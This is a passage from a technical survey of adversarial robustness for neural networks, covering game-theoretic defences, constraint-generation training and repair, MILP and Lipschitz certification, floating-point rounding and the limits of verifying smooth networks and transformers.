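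(Quadri's table labels these attacks k = 1 and k = 3, but the stronger is probably k = 5. The text uses that label, and otherwise all four networks would become more accurate as k rose from 3 to 5.)

For the other pair, the accuracy of the mixed strategies ranged from 35.96% to 46.14%. It improved noticeably only when the defender was at least 60% sure of facing the weaker attacker.

The evidence doesn't support Quadri's conclusion that mixing is the best solution when the attacker's type is unknown. The mixed strategy beats each network in the condition where that network does worst, which is strong attack for the ordinary network and original images for the retrained one. On attacked images, the retrained VGG13 achieved about 63% against the weak attack and 46.92% against the strong one, both better than the mixture. The retrained networks are also unusually bad at classifying original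 images. Guessing would get 10% right, and the larger of Gao and colleagues' two adversarially trained networks got 72%.

A more basic problem is that, under Quadri's payoff formulas as printed, the defender has no reason to randomise. The universal payoff equals the selective payoff plus 1 − A(D), which is never negative, so an attacker never does better with the selective strategy. Both types of attacker can therefore play the universal strategy whatever the defender does. The defender's expected accuracy is then a weighted average of two fixed numbers, and using the better network all the time is at least as good as any mixture.

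Quadri (2025), in the thesis *Adversarial training for machine learning classifiers against multiple adversaries*, calls the Bayesian formulation a scalable foundation for training. The integer program takes little compute at this size, but each new type of attacker requires more attacked images and possibly another retrained network.

### Three meanings of "multiple adversaries"

SMA, Quadri's game and the work of Gross and colleagues all involve more than two participants, but they solve different problems. In SMA, each malicious training message has its own attacker, and all of them attack. The attackers want to send different messages but work in the same way, so adding more of them represents more varied spam but doesn't prepare the filter for a new method of attack.

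Quadri's attackers differ in method, or at least in strength, and each can attack the whole data set. The defender faces one at a time and weights the losses by how likely each type is. A rare type therefore has little influence on the optimal strategy, even if its attacks do great damage. A defender who can't estimate these probabilities might prefer to minimise the loss from the worst type.

Gross and colleagues model a game between one attacker and a defender with several networks. Adding a network cannot hurt the defender, because the defender can ignore it. In either of the other games, adding an attack method can make the defender's best outcome worse.

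### Attacks outside the list

An equilibrium over a fixed list of attacks guarantees nothing about other attacks. In the table of two networks and two attacks, the mixed strategy limits the expected loss to 2/3. If the attacker discovers a third attack that fools both networks, the loss rises to 1 however the defender randomises. This is realistic, since Gross and colleagues found such attacks on their small networks whenever they allowed large changes. Quadri's attackers cannot search for one input that fools both versions of the network.

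A mixed strategy may still work reasonably well against attacks it was not designed for. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017), both the learner and the attacker randomise. The paper reports a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in the design. Its tests covered handwritten digits, spam and malware, but an attack they did not include could still succeed.

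In a zero-sum game, constraint generation can turn a result for a list of attacks into a guarantee for the whole perturbation set. Once an exact oracle finds no attack in the set that causes a higher expected loss than those on the list, the equilibrium over the list is also an equilibrium over the full set.

For a mixture of a few ReLU networks, the oracle could be a MILP that maximises the total probability of the networks that an altered image fools. It would handle one image at a time, rather than putting all the attacks and images into one program as Gross and colleagues did. Each call would still have to encode every network in the mixture, so it would be harder than verifying a single network.

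## Constraint generation in the training and repair of networks, 2016 to 2026

SMA's MILP solves for the weights of a linear filter, and a verification MILP solves for an attack on a network. A program that hardened a network directly would have to solve for the network's weights and the attacks at the same time, so every layer would multiply unknowns together. Researchers have found several ways to avoid these products since 2016, but each has a drawback, usually that it provides no certificate or works only on small networks.

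### Products in every layer

Take a network with one input x and two ReLUs, whose output is

v1 max{0, w1x} + v2 max{0, w2x}.

If the weights and the input are all variables, the first layer multiplies w1 by x, the second multiplies the result by v1, and each further layer adds another multiplication. Constraint generation removes only the first layer's products of variables, because the oracle supplies each attacked input as a constant.

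The McCormick inequalities were exact for SMA's products because one factor was always binary, but here both factors can be fractions. Suppose v lies between −1 and 1 and a unit's output lies between 0 and 1. At v = 0 and an output of 1/2, the inequalities allow any value from −1/2 to 1/2 for the product, although the true value is 0. A solver can reduce the error by splitting the variables' ranges, but there is one such product for each combination of second-layer weight and attack.

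The set of acceptable weights is also not convex, so a linear constraint that removes unacceptable networks can remove acceptable ones too. For example, suppose the output must be at least 1 when x = 1. The weights w1 = v1 = 1 and w2 = v2 = 0 satisfy this, and so does the same network with its two units swapped. Halfway between them, all four weights are 1/2 and the output is only 1/2.

### Fine-tuning on the examples of one attack

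The simplest way to avoid the products is to train the weights by gradient descent and use optimisation only to find attacks, as RAD does. Bastani and colleagues did this in 2016 with their linear program, which searches for an adversarial example in the linear region around each image. They added the examples it found to the training data, continued training at a lower learning rate, then attacked the original training images again for a second round. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of LeNet on examples from the earlier gradient-based search. The table gives the results after two rounds, again for pixel changes of up to 20 on a scale of 255.

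| Version of LeNet | Accuracy on original images | Images fooled, gradient search | Images fooled, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on gradient-search examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning the network on examples from the gradient search removed a quarter of the failures that search found, but the linear program still found almost as many as before. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting to one attack algorithm. Fine-tuning on the linear program's examples reduced the failures found by both methods, though the reduction was smaller for the gradient search.

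The two sets of examples differed in how they were selected as well as how they were found. Pixel values must be whole numbers, and rounding can undo an attack, so Bastani and colleagues kept only examples that the network got wrong by some margin. They used a margin of 3 for the linear program but 0.15 for the gradient search, which found far fewer examples when the margin was larger. Some of the linear program's advantage may come from training on more serious errors.

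Measured robustness depends on the attack used. A faster attack, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, fooled the original LeNet on only one of the 10,000 test images.

One round of fine-tuning on the 23-layer CIFAR-10 network lowered the share of images for which the linear program found an adversarial example only from 61.5% to 59.6%, and accuracy on original images fell by about one percentage point. None of the fine-tuned networks has a certificate, and the 5.03% is only a lower bound on the share of images with adversarial examples.

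### Repair with a verifier as the oracle

Given enough time, a complete verifier will find an adversarial example if one exists, which makes it a better oracle. In counterexample-guided repair, the user specifies a set of inputs and what the network must do on all of them, such as keep the same label throughout a ball around an image. The verifier searches for an input that violates this requirement, training corrects the network's output on that input, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds no such input.

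*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses counterexample-guided repair as constraint generation. The master problem minimises the training loss, or the distance from the original parameters, subject to correct behaviour on every counterexample found so far. If the repair loop stops, the network is certified for the whole input set. It is also a minimum of the full problem, usually a local one, because the master problem contained only some of the full problem's constraints.

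Whether the loop always stops depends on the model. For a linear model and an input set with flat sides, such as a box, the worst violation is always at a corner. Once the master problem includes a corner, the model behaves correctly there, so the oracle can't return it again. The loop must therefore end, because there are finitely many corners. Boetius and colleagues extend the argument to single ReLU and sigmoid neurons on a box. This works because increasing one input while holding the others constant moves the output in only one direction. But a box around a 784-pixel image has 2^784 corners, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the loop ends quickly.

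If the input set is unbounded, the loop can run forever. Boetius and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs and one adjustable parameter θ, in which the rule is

max{0, θ − x} + max{0, −θ} ≥ 1 for every real x,

and the objective is to minimise max{0, −θ}. Suppose training starts at θ = 0. The verifier returns x = 0, where the left side is 0. Raising θ to 1 corrects this at no cost to the objective, but the verifier then returns x = 1, training raises θ to 2, and so on. The best solution that works for every x is θ = −1, and the loop moves further away from it each round.

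The question is still open for networks with bounded input sets, such as perturbation sets. The argument about corners fails because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the set and can move when the parameters change. But the counterexamples can't grow without bound either.

The proofs for linear models and single neurons also require the verifier to return the worst violation, while most verifiers stop at the first one they find. Suppose the rule is θ − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and the objective is to keep θ as close to 0 as possible. A verifier that returned x = 1 would end the loop in one round, but one that returned 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2, would keep it going forever.

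A safety margin would prevent this. If training had to achieve θ − x ≥ 0.01 at each counterexample, while the verifier still required only θ − x ≥ 0, every round would raise θ by more than 0.01 and the loop would end within about 100 rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd's proof extends this to networks with bounded inputs and parameters, as long as training can solve the master problem each time. However, the proof's upper bound on the number of rounds is enormous.

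Boetius and colleagues repaired an MNIST network, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study and some smaller models. Finding the worst violation usually reduced the number of rounds, but each round took longer, so verifiers that stopped early were faster in most cases on the MNIST and aircraft networks. Repairing the MNIST network was faster still when they searched for counterexamples with PGD first and used the verifier only once PGD found no more. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations.

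For linear regression models with a single input, Boetius and colleagues dropped the repair loop. The worst violation is always at one end of the input range, so they included the constraints for both ends in a quadratic program from the start. After this repair, 72% of the models met the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier repair loops. Because the quadratic program finds a solution whenever one exists, the remaining 28% presumably could not meet the limit.

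Repair is the only method in this section that ends with a certificate for a multilayer ReLU network over a whole perturbation set. The certificate covers only the rules the user supplied, and repair needs a verifier fast enough to run many times.

### Networks with binary units

Another way to deal with the products is to make one factor binary again. Kurtz and Bah (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, train networks whose units output 1 if the incoming sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. From the second layer on, every product is a weight times a binary variable, which McCormick inequalities represent exactly.

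Binary units also make it easier to choose M. Dividing all the weights and the threshold in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which units switch on, so the program can restrict them to values between −1 and 1. Setting M = 1 is then safe for the products, whereas SMA could need a value in the hundreds.

The drawback is that the program needs a separate binary variable for each unit on each training example, so a hidden layer of 100 units requires 100,000 variables for 1,000 examples. Kurtz and Bah therefore tested the exact program only on small problems, with one hidden layer of up to 100 units and at most a few hundred training examples.

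On a data set of 699 breast tumours with nine features each, the solver proved that its network with 25 hidden units was optimal on the training data, but that network labelled only 69.3% of the test cases correctly, so the optimal fit did not ensure good predictions. A local search on the same program, which alternates between groups of variables, reached 95.0%, and a ReLU network trained by gradient descent reached 91.4%.

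To handle larger problems, Kurtz and Bah cluster the training examples and force all the examples in a cluster to switch on the same units. In each round, the algorithm solves the program for a random batch of 32 or 64 examples and splits the cluster with the most errors. This allowed them to train networks with three layers of 100 units. But on 1,797 digit images of 64 pixels, such a network took more than nine hours to train and labelled 18.3% of the test images correctly. Gradient descent took about two seconds and labelled 98.8% correctly.

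Making the program robust requires changing only the first-layer constraints. If each feature can change by at most r, the sum entering a unit can change by at most r times the total absolute value of the unit's weights. The program requires every first-layer sum to stay on the same side of its threshold even after the largest possible change. The second layer then receives the same zeros and ones for every input in the perturbation set, so the label can't change. The program doesn't need an attack oracle because the worst case has a simple formula.

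This certifies that the label is constant around each training example in the program, but not that it is correct. The clustering algorithm weakens the guarantee further, because the constraints cover only the examples in the batch that produced the final network. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since a first-layer unit could often switch without changing the label. On the iris data set, with features scaled from 0 to 1, setting r = 0.3 lowered accuracy on unaltered flowers from 89.5% to 28.2%, below the one-third expected from guessing among the three kinds of flower.

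Kurtz and Bah tested the robust networks by randomly shifting every feature up or down by a fixed amount. On the tumour data, with shifts of 0.2, the best robust network classified 93.9% of cases correctly, compared with 93.4% without the robust constraints. With shifts of 0.5, every robust network did worse than the ordinary binary network. Random shifts are a much weaker test than shifts in the worst direction, which an attacker would choose.

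### Linear constraints from a few adversarial examples

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, keep ordinary ReLU networks and approximate the products. They start from a trained network with parameters ŵ and a small, fixed set of adversarial examples. The aim is to correct these examples while changing the network as little as possible:

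minimise ‖w − ŵ‖²

subject to

- f_y(x̃; w) ≥ f_j(x̃; w) + δ for every example x̃ and every wrong label j
- training loss at w ≤ training loss at ŵ

Here f_y is the score of the correct label, f_j is the score of a wrong label, and δ is a small margin such as 0.00001. Zhao and Kronqvist sometimes relax the limit on the training loss, because correcting many examples may be impossible without raising the loss.

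They replace each constraint with a linear approximation. If g(w) is the correct label's lead over a wrong label, the approximation at parameters wᵏ is

g(wᵏ) + ∇g(wᵏ)·(w − wᵏ) ≥ δ.

The master problem then has a quadratic objective, linear constraints and no binary variables, and Gurobi can solve it for networks of moderate size. The solution gives a new point wᵏ. The algorithm approximates all the constraints again at wᵏ and adds the results to the master problem. With 50 examples and ten labels, each round adds 451 constraints, including one for the training loss, so 20 rounds add about 9,000.

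The generated constraints are therefore new approximations of the same requirements, not new attacks, and they can be wrong. In the earlier network with two ReLUs, where the output at x = 1 must be at least 1, approximating the requirement at w1 = v1 = 1 and w2 = v2 = 0 gives v1 + w1 ≥ 2. This constraint excludes the equally good network with the units swapped. It also permits v1 = 2 and w1 = 0, which gives an output of 0 if the other two weights stay at 0.

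Because of such errors, the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and the master problem's solution may be worse than the original network. Zhao and Kronqvist therefore test ten networks per round, spaced evenly along the line from ŵ to the new solution. They discard any network that another one matches or beats on both training loss and constraint violation, then choose from the rest by a weighted sum of the two.

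The 10 to 50 adversarial examples came from running PGD on the training images and keeping the most badly misclassified ones for each label. Pixel values could change by up to 0.1 on MNIST, and colour values by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the settings with the highest accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Parameters | Examples | Original images, before and after | PGD, before and after |
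|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 40,908 | 50 | 97.81% → 97.82% | 3.74% → 62.39% |
| MNIST, larger | 162,710 | 50 | 98.55% → 98.46% | 4.02% → 65.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 174,970 | 40 | 82.79% → 82.18% | 30.50% → 43.86% |

Even with ten examples, one per digit, Zhao and Kronqvist's method raised the larger MNIST network's accuracy under PGD to 45.87%. Adding 50 adversarial examples to the ordinary training data had almost no effect on the same network, which reached only 5.53%, but this is a weak baseline because 50 examples have little influence among 60,000 training images. With full adversarial training, Xiao and colleagues proved robustness for about 94% of test images at the same pixel limit. Zhao and Kronqvist's method is therefore mainly interesting when adversarial examples are scarce.

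The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates the network's robustness. PGD took only three steps in that test, and a single-step attack lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy further, to 42.35%. A well-tuned PGD attack should be at least as strong as a single-step attack.

Fine-tuning was slow for networks of this size, taking two to nine hours on a laptop processor for the larger MNIST network and 19 to 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Each time they solved the master problem for the CIFAR-10 network, Zhao and Kronqvist held 80% of the weights in each layer constant. Evaluating candidate networks took most of the time and could be done in parallel.

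The fine-tuned networks are not certified as robust. Zhao and Kronqvist prove that some finite set of examples is enough to make an optimal solution robust. If the network labels an example correctly by a margin of δ, it also labels all sufficiently close inputs correctly, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the perturbation set. But if the scores change about as fast as the pixels do, a margin of 0.00001 protects only against changes of roughly that size. Covering all pixel changes up to 0.1 would then take more than 10^2,000 examples per image. Zhao and Kronqvist acknowledge that the number can be too large to be practical.

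### Mixtures of trained networks

*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) mixes networks that are already trained, so the only unknowns are the share λᵢ of each network i. At a given input, each network's output is a constant, and the mixture's output is the sum of λᵢ times network i's output. This sum is linear in the shares, which allows the master problem to be a linear program.

The master problem minimises the networks' average training loss, weighted by their shares in the mixture, subject to constraints on its output at chosen inputs. A constraint might require an average probability above 0.5 for the correct label of a perturbed digit. A solution may violate a constraint at a high penalty, so the problem is always feasible.

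The networks are the columns of this program, and CG4AI generates them as needed. Each constraint has a dual value, the rate at which the optimal loss would rise as the constraint tightened. CG4AI trains each new network to minimise its loss minus its contributions to satisfying the constraints, each weighted by that constraint's dual value.

Suppose network A has a loss of 1 and gives a perturbed digit's correct label a probability of 0.2, while network B has a loss of 2 and a probability of 0.8. The program mixes them equally to reach a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1.5. The dual price is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because moving from A to B raises the loss by 1 and the probability by 0.6. A new network C has a loss of 1.2 and a probability of 0.6. Its loss minus the dual price times its probability is 1.2 − 1.67 × 0.6 = 0.2. The same calculation gives about 0.67 for both A and B, so C is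 worth adding. The new optimum is one quarter A and three quarters C, with a loss of 1.15.

Training a ReLU network finds only a local minimum, so failing to find a useful new network doesn't prove that the mixture is optimal. The algorithm also generates constraints: it uses an attack to search for inputs that the current mixture gets wrong, and adds a constraint to the master problem for each one it finds.

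Magnouche and colleagues tested this on MNIST with networks of four hidden units, 10 to 1,000 training images and up to 400 networks in a mixture. For the robustness test, a greedy attack flipped up to 100 of each image's 784 pixels, choosing those with the greatest effect on the predicted probability. Every perturbed digit that fooled the classifier became a constraint.

The reported accuracies are for ordinary test images, not attacked ones, so they don't measure robustness. With 100 training images, the mixture trained on perturbed digits labelled 60.0% of test images correctly, against 52.4% for a single network. With 1,000 training images, the mixture was slightly worse than the single network, at 76.7% against 77.3%, although Magnouche and colleagues write that it surpasses it.

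A version that used the training images as constraints did better, reaching 85.7% with 1,000 images. But a mixture of up to 400 networks can have 1,600 hidden units, while the baseline had four. Combining many small networks usually improves accuracy even without constraints, so the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the constraints.

When the master problem satisfies a constraint without incurring the penalty, the mixture is guaranteed to label that perturbed digit correctly. The guarantee covers only that input, and changing one more pixel could fool the mixture again. Certifying a whole perturbation set would require an exact oracle. Magnouche and colleagues point out that a MILP could serve as one for networks with one hidden layer, but they used the greedy attack on MNIST and a general-purpose search in their main application, network routing.

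### Adversarial examples that survive retraining

Hardening a network by retraining assumes that an attack on the current network is still informative about the retrained one. In *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, Rambau and Richter of the University of Bayreuth measured how often adversarial examples still work after retraining, and used a MILP to find ones more likely to keep working.

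They extended Fischetti and Jo's program to encode six networks at once. All six must give a single altered image the same chosen wrong label, with the 20% margin that Fischetti and Jo used. The networks had three hidden layers of eight units and classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One was the original network, and the other five had the same design and were trained from scratch on the same data.

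Rambau and Richter computed one example for an image from each of the ten classes, then tested it on 15 newly trained networks that had not been part of the program. Ordinary MILP examples produced the chosen label on 0% to 13% of these networks, depending on the image. Examples computed against six networks did so on 7% to 67%, with an average of 42%. Including other errors, about three quarters of the predictions on these examples were wrong, compared with 44% for the ordinary examples. Some of the new networks may have mislabelled the original images too, since their accuracy was only about 84%.

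The durable examples required a total pixel change 1.2 to 2.3 times as large. Finding them took between five minutes and almost nine hours, while the ordinary program needed at most 16 seconds.

When Rambau and Richter replaced the five retrained networks with slightly altered copies of the original, the resulting adversarial examples were no better than ordinary ones at fooling a network after retraining. Networks trained from different random starting points had similar accuracy but very different weights, so copies with slightly altered weights did not represent them.

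An adversarial example computed for one network may therefore be a poor constraint on a network trained from a new starting point. Examples that fool several networks might be more useful for hardening, but Rambau and Richter studied the attack without training a network on these examples or certifying one.

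## What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate doesn't cover new inputs or other kinds of perturbation, and it usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact. A MILP proof also requires the network to be piecewise linear, which rules out many current designs.

### From test images to new inputs

The exact adversarial error of 4.38% that Tjeng and colleagues found for one MNIST network applies only to the 10,000 images tested. If future digits come from the same source as these images, the share that an attacker could get misclassified is probably between 4.0% and 4.8%. With only 200 test images, the margin of error can reach seven percentage points either way. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses MILPs to check the balls around several images together, and examines a ball separately only if it looks vulnerable.

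The estimate doesn't show which new digits are vulnerable, and it doesn't hold if the attacker chooses the starting image. There is about a 99% chance that at least one of 100 random digits is vulnerable.

One solution is to certify each input when it arrives. The correct label is then unknown, so the certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same label. Complete verifiers are usually too slow for this, but Lipschitz-based certification is fast. It uses a constant L that limits how much the winning label's lead over another label can change per unit of change in the input. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε can reverse it. For example, with L = 5 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 2 can fall by at most 1.5, so the label stays ahead.

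Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certifies inputs in 2 to 16 milliseconds each on a laptop, after computing the constants once for each network. But the Lipschitz constant L has to hold for all inputs, so it overstates how sensitive the network is near most of them. For a CIFAR-10 network, 20.5% of the test images had neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example, even before Murray allowed for rounding.

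### Guarantees for every input

An ordinary certificate proves local robustness, which covers one input, whereas global robustness covers all possible inputs. The simplest definition of global robustness would require that no small change to any input changes its label. A network can't meet this definition for inputs near the border between two labels, which Cheng and colleagues had to exclude, so researchers use weaker definitions.

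*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) bounds how much a network's outputs can change. Its MILP contains two copies of the network and maximises the difference between their outputs over all pairs of nearby inputs. The bound guarantees a label only if that label's score leads by enough. For example, if no score can change by more than 1, a lead of more than 2 is enough.

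The program is much harder to solve than a local one because it has twice as many ReLUs, and far more of them are unstable when the input can be anything. Relaxing each copy separately also ignores the similarity between their inputs. In an example with three ReLUs, the output can change by at most 0.2, but separate relaxations allow a change of 2.85. Wang and colleagues add variables for the difference between each pair of matching units, which lowers the bound to 0.275 because a ReLU never increases the difference between two sums. By also splitting the network into smaller parts, they bounded the output change of networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours. They report that exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

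Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, guarantee the label itself, but only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, measured as the winning label's lead over the next one. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the most confident input whose label a permitted change can alter. That input's confidence is the threshold, and every input above it keeps its label under the permitted change. If the MILP solver runs out of time, its upper and lower bounds still give a range for the threshold.

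VHAGaR handled networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons under a three-hour limit per problem. The table gives average thresholds for an MNIST network with 550 neurons, as percentages of the highest confidence that any input can produce.

| Change to the image | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% |
| Brightness by up to 0.25 | 29–31% |
| Black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% |
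| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% |
| Shift of 1 to 3 pixels both across and down | 93% |
| Rotation by exactly 10° | 80–81% |

On the same scale, the most confident images in the data set reach only about 30%. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the guarantee therefore typically covers no real digits. The threshold is so high because the program searches over every possible image, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could in theory restrict the search to meaningful images, but nobody has a formal description of those. A real digit below the threshold may still be locally robust.

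Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, also found that confidence-based definitions can be too strict, so that even networks that seem secure fail them. They propose counting a change of label only if the network is confident about both the original and the altered input. This makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain cases. Their tool verified networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. One network classifies particles at CERN, and another recognises human activity from wearable sensors. They say the previous limit was 15 ReLUs, although VHAGaR had already handled larger networks using a different measure of confidence.

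*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to the differences between two copies of a network. Each split separates the case where a unit's incoming sum is larger in the first copy from the case where it is larger in the second. The method is incomplete because knowing which sum is larger doesn't determine how much of the difference passes through the ReLU. On networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, it solved 319 of 817 problems, 204 of which needed branching. For images, however, "global" here means a box around a single image, in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 12/256.

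### From one perturbation set to another

A MILP can search a perturbation set exactly if the set is a union of polytopes, which are regions with finitely many flat sides. Limiting the change to each pixel gives a box, and limiting the total change also gives a polytope. Limiting the straight-line distance gives a round ball, which requires a quadratic constraint or an enclosing polytope.

A verifier can cover several kinds of change by certifying against each one separately. If it certifies 90% of images against one kind and 80% against another, between 70% and 80% of images have both certificates. Separate certificates still don't cover combinations, such as an image that is both brightened and shifted.

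A certificate for one distance measure may guarantee little under another. Murray's MNIST certificates cover straight-line distances up to 0.3. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by the same amount reaches that distance at about 0.011 per pixel, so the certificates guarantee robustness only up to about a ninth of the usual per-pixel limit of 0.1.

Some familiar image changes are easy to describe with linear constraints. Brightening adds the same number to every pixel, except those that reach the maximum value. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. For a known image, the result is linear in the weights, so a MILP can treat them as variables and search over many blurs at once.

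Rotation is harder because the pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. As the angle changes, the image follows a curve through the space of possible images. A verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals and enclose each part of the curve in a polytope. A certificate for the polytope then covers every rotation in that interval. But the polytope also contains images that are not rotations, so an adversarial example inside it may be a false alarm. VHAGaR avoids this problem by allowing only one fixed angle at a time, so its result for 10° does not cover 9°. Shifts by whole pixels are simpler, since shifting by one to three pixels both across and down gives only nine cases.

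Attacks on real systems often fall outside these sets. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes modern cars misreading traffic signs, including one on which someone had altered the digit 3. A mark like this changes a few pixels a lot, while a typical certificate covers only small changes to each pixel. VHAGaR can cover a patch if its position is known, even if its pixels take any value, but a camera also sees the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The paper's example of a single changed pixel that makes a network classify a red traffic light as green also falls outside a small box, although a verifier could cover it by using a separate set for each pixel.

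A certificate also doesn't cover attacks on the training data. Suppose an attacker adds training images that teach a network to misread any sign with a yellow sticker. The network could still be robust around every test image without a sticker, and the certificates for those images would be correct. Hardened spam filters and malware detectors can likewise fail against attackers who don't behave as the threat model assumes.

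### Rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove results about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation introduces a small rounding error. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

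Rounding can affect both the network and the program that certifies it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) addresses rounding in the certifier. It presents a Lipschitz-based certifier that is written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Earlier certifiers relied on approximations that could underestimate the network's sensitivity.

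The new certifier still assumed that the network used exact arithmetic. Murray showed that its certificates can therefore be false for the deployed network. For three normally trained networks in the common 32-bit format, Murray found false certificates only when the permitted perturbation was at most about two millionths. A search around certified test images at the usual perturbation sizes found no false certificates, but this does not prove that none exist.

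Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead:

lead > L × ε + E,

where E limits how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere in the perturbation set. In the earlier example, the lead was 2 and L × ε was 1.5, so the certificate remains valid as long as E is less than 0.5. Running the network on the input at higher precision and measuring the actual rounding error can give a smaller E.

The following table shows the share of test images that the network labels correctly and Murray's method certifies.

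| Data set | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Accounting for rounding removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the changes that the certificate allows. On that network, the share of inputs certified by GPUPoly, an existing verifier, fell much further, from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray undercounted its rounding errors. Both methods kept all their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

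Murray's proofs are machine-checked, but the program that ran these experiments is not. The tests covered only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory doesn't cover sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs the computer has to round, or specialised hardware that doesn't follow standard floating-point rules.

MILP verifiers have made less progress with rounding. Murray describes FMIPVerify, a MILP verifier that accounts for floating-point arithmetic, but its developers tested it on images of just 7 × 7 pixels. Integer-only networks suit a MILP better because integer variables can represent their arithmetic exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas take this approach in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*.

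Another option is to translate the network into C code and verify that code, including its floating-point operations. Murray notes that one benchmark for this approach has networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and that current tools solve few of its problems. Tsao and Talbot propose another type of solver in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*.

The leading verifiers haven't adopted these remedies. According to Murray, three of the top four tools in the 2025 competition (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA) assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. The other, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its own calculations.

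### Smooth activations

Some networks replace ReLUs with smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A MILP can only approximate such a curve with straight segments. Between −3 and 3, keeping the error below 0.01 takes up to 19 segments of equal width, and keeping it below 0.0001 takes up to 187. In the simplest encoding, each segment needs its own binary variable, so a network with 1,000 tanh units could need 19,000 binary variables even at the lower accuracy.

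The proof must also account for the approximation error. If each segment is within 0.01 of the curve, the program must allow the unit's output to be up to 0.01 above or below the segment. Otherwise, the certificate applies to the approximation and not to the network. These margins add up across units and layers, so the verifier may fail to certify a robust input. Bound propagation avoids the binary variables by enclosing the curve between two straight lines, but it has to split the unit's range repeatedly to reduce the error.

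Finding an adversarial example is much easier, because it takes only one input that fools the network. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, looked for the smallest total change that would make a smooth network misclassify a digit with at least 60% confidence. They compared two ways of representing the network. The first, which gives the solver variables and constraints for every unit, took more than three hours for a network with 5 million parameters and did not solve the problem within five hours for one with 18 million.

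The second approach treats the whole network as a single function, and a GPU supplies its values and derivatives to the solver. This took three seconds for a digit classifier with 274 million parameters, and the same for a power-grid problem containing a network with 592 million parameters.

These are local searches, so they don't prove that no smaller change would work. For the 5-million-parameter network, the first method found a total change of 6.1 and the second found 5.9, so 6.1 was not the smallest possible, and 5.9 may not be either. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their faster method is unsuitable for global optimisation, because the solver can't use the network's internal structure to build a relaxation. They suggest combining it with bounds from a method such as CROWN.

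### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are even harder to verify. Their attention layers compare pieces of the input by multiplying numbers that both depend on that input. The layers then use exponentials to turn the results into weights, and multiply those weights by other numbers that depend on the input.

Linear constraints describe such products poorly. The McCormick inequalities are loose when both factors can be fractions, as in training, and they don't capture any connection between the factors. For example, if two numbers between −1 and 1 are always equal, their product can never be negative, but when both are 0 the inequalities allow it to be −1. An attention layer contains many such products, and the errors carry into later layers and build up.

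Researchers have proved some properties of small transformers. DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, handled text classifiers with up to 12 layers. It bounded the effect of small changes to the numbers that represent a word. It also proved for some sentences that no combination of synonym replacements would change the predicted sentiment. Checking every combination separately quickly becomes impractical, because a sentence with five synonyms for each of ten words has about 60 million versions.

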